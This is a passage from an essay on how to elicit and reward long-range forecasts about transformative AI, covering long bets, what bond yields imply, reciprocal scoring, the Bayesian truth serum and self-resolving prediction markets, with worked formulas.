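A person who gave fast growth a 25% chance would then refuse a bet that looks attractive to anyone who puts the chance above 20%. If dollars lose value in the same way for Moll, he should accept the bet as long as he thinks that chance is below a third. Both sides agreed to adjust the stakes for inflation, but that doesn't remove this problem.

Bets on distant dates can also tie up money for years. If a stake earns nothing during the bet but could have earned 5% a year above inflation elsewhere, even someone certain to win an even-money bet would earn more by investing the stake if the bet lasts more than about 14 years (ln 2 / ln 1.05). Kapor and Kurzweil's bet runs for 27 years. Gwern adjusted for this kind of cost in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* and concluded that the site hosting their bet wasn't a good way even to raise money for charity.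 Play-money bets have the same problem. One trader on the olympiad market thought the price was a bargain but complained that the bet would mostly lock up his funds.

MacAskill and Moll avoided this by leaving the money with the bettors and relying on their reputations, so each side has to trust the other until 2034. Colbourn said he had offered to bet up to $250,000 but found it difficult to guarantee that he would pay. A bet between Caplan and Karnofsky requires even more trust. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if AI's effects on the world are large enough by the end of 2044, and Caplan himself decides whether it is plausible that they were.

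A small stake can also attract attention. deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says a wager is the only way left to have scepticism taken seriously. Colbourn wanted to show how serious he was, and thought a smaller sum wouldn't have had the same impact. Marcus has publicly offered to bet Musk several times. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) made the first offer, and Musk didn't respond to two later offers of a million dollars. Refusing a bet may suggest a lack of confidence, but less so for Musk, who has little reason to care about a million dollars either way. Marcus and Brundage have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

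### What interest rates can tell us

Many people who would never sign a bet about AI hold bonds, and bond prices depend partly on what investors expect of the next few decades. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, used this to argue that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have almost none. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. In the standard model,

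real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg,

where ρ combines impatience with the yearly chance of dying, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

Suppose ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, which gives a rate of 3%. If investors were certain that 15% growth would begin in ten years and continue, the rate from then on would be 16%. A 30-year bond should then pay an average of (10 × 3 + 20 × 16)/30, or about 12%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would instead add about 5 percentage points to the 3% rate. When Chow and his colleagues wrote, the real yield on long-term US government bonds was below 2%, so investors as a group weren't confident of either outcome.

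The same model shows that rates are much less sensitive to a modest probability. If investors give the fast-growth future a 10% chance, a bond that pays $1 in 30 years should cost

0.9 × e^(−0.9) + 0.1 × e^(−3.5) = $0.369,

which is a yield of 3.3% instead of 3%. Nobody could detect a difference of 0.3 points among everything else that moves bond markets, such as inflation and government debt. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2 points. Low rates are therefore good evidence against a market that is sure of transformative AI, but they can't tell us whether investors give it no chance or one in ten.

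Critics mainly doubt that investors' beliefs are good evidence about AI, since most investors may never have considered the question carefully. Chow and his colleagues reply that anyone who knows better can profit by betting against long-term bonds, and that such trades should correct the price. A trader doesn't have to wait for AI to arrive, because bond prices will fall as soon as other investors agree with her. But she may have to pay to hold her position for years until then, and if they agree only when AI is about to kill everyone, she gains nothing. The few people who feel strongly about AI also have little money compared with the bond market.

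In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields fell, on average, around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, yields should have risen.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Proper scores can't yet reward anyone for a careful forecast of 2100. Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock (2021) proposed a way to do so in *Reciprocal Scoring*. It works as follows:

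1. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100.
3. The organisers score each forecaster by how close her answer is to the other group's median.
4. They pay the rewards immediately, without waiting for the outcome.

If a forecaster thinks the other group is skilled and trying to be accurate, she will expect its median forecast to be close to the truth. Her best guess at that median is then usually her own best estimate, so she has a reason to work hard on the question and answer honestly.

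Karger and his colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in two studies. One used questions whose answers would soon be known, so that they could compare it with ordinary scoring. Forecasters rewarded for predicting the other group's forecasts were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome. The other study asked how different policies would affect deaths from Covid-19. Nobody could check the answers, because governments would adopt only some of the policies. Separate groups gave similar estimates, which shows that the method gives consistent answers, but the groups may have agreed because they had read the same news.

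The Forecasting Research Institute used reciprocal scoring for the long-term questions in its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%. In both groups, participants who predicted other people's answers better tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. But most participants gave low estimates, and someone with a typical opinion may find it easier to guess what others think, so this pattern may not mean that better forecasters were less worried.

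Reciprocal scoring can also reward a shared error. Suppose Ana still gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving within three years, but she knows that nearly everyone in the other group will say 10%. If her penalty is the squared distance from their median, it will be

(0.40 − 0.10)² = 0.09 if she reports 40%, and 0 if she reports 10%.

Ana does best to report 10%, and so does anyone else who privately agrees with her. The organisers see two groups in perfect agreement. If AI arrives, everyone who said 10% would have a Brier score of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for Ana's honest answer, but the rewards would already have gone to people who hid their real estimates.

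Something like this could easily have happened in the 2022 tournament. The superforecasters thought AI very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the olympiad by July 2025. Under reciprocal scoring, a participant who gave it a 60% chance would have received one of the worst scores, even though AI did reach that standard in time. The method therefore seems most useful when forecasters have much the same evidence and need a reason to think carefully about it, and least useful when a minority knows something the rest don't.

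### Rewarding surprising answers, and trusting the last trader

The Bayesian truth serum tries to give a minority a reason to be honest. Dražen Prelec (2004) introduced it in *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data*. Respondents each give an answer and estimate how many others will give it, and they score well if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of researchers say that AGI will arrive by 2030, but the typical prediction was that 20% would say so. Then

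score for "yes" = ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41
score for "no" = ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13.

Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately. The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone who believes AGI will arrive in 2030 will predict a larger share for that date than a sceptic would, so she expects her honest answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec's proof also assumes a large group whose members started from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have since seen. AI forecasters don't fit this well, since many work in a few close circles and have known each other's dates for years. Nobody seems to have published a serious trial of the method on when AGI will arrive.

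Self-resolving prediction markets instead use a late forecast in place of the outcome. In the version by Siddarth Srinivasan, Ezra Karger and Yiling Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders give their probabilities one after another and can see all the earlier ones. After each forecast there is a fixed chance that the market closes. If the final probability is 30%, a trader who reported p receives a score of

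0.3 × ln p + 0.7 × ln(1 − p),

which is highest at p = 30%. The last few traders get a flat fee, because nobody comes after them to provide a reference.

Traders don't know when the market will close, so each has to predict what a better-informed successor will report. If they all start from the same beliefs and expect one another to be honest, they do best by reporting honestly too. But if they expect everyone to repeat the opening price, they earn the most by repeating it, whatever they know about AI. The paper is theoretical, and there seems to be no well-documented trial of this design on AI dates either.
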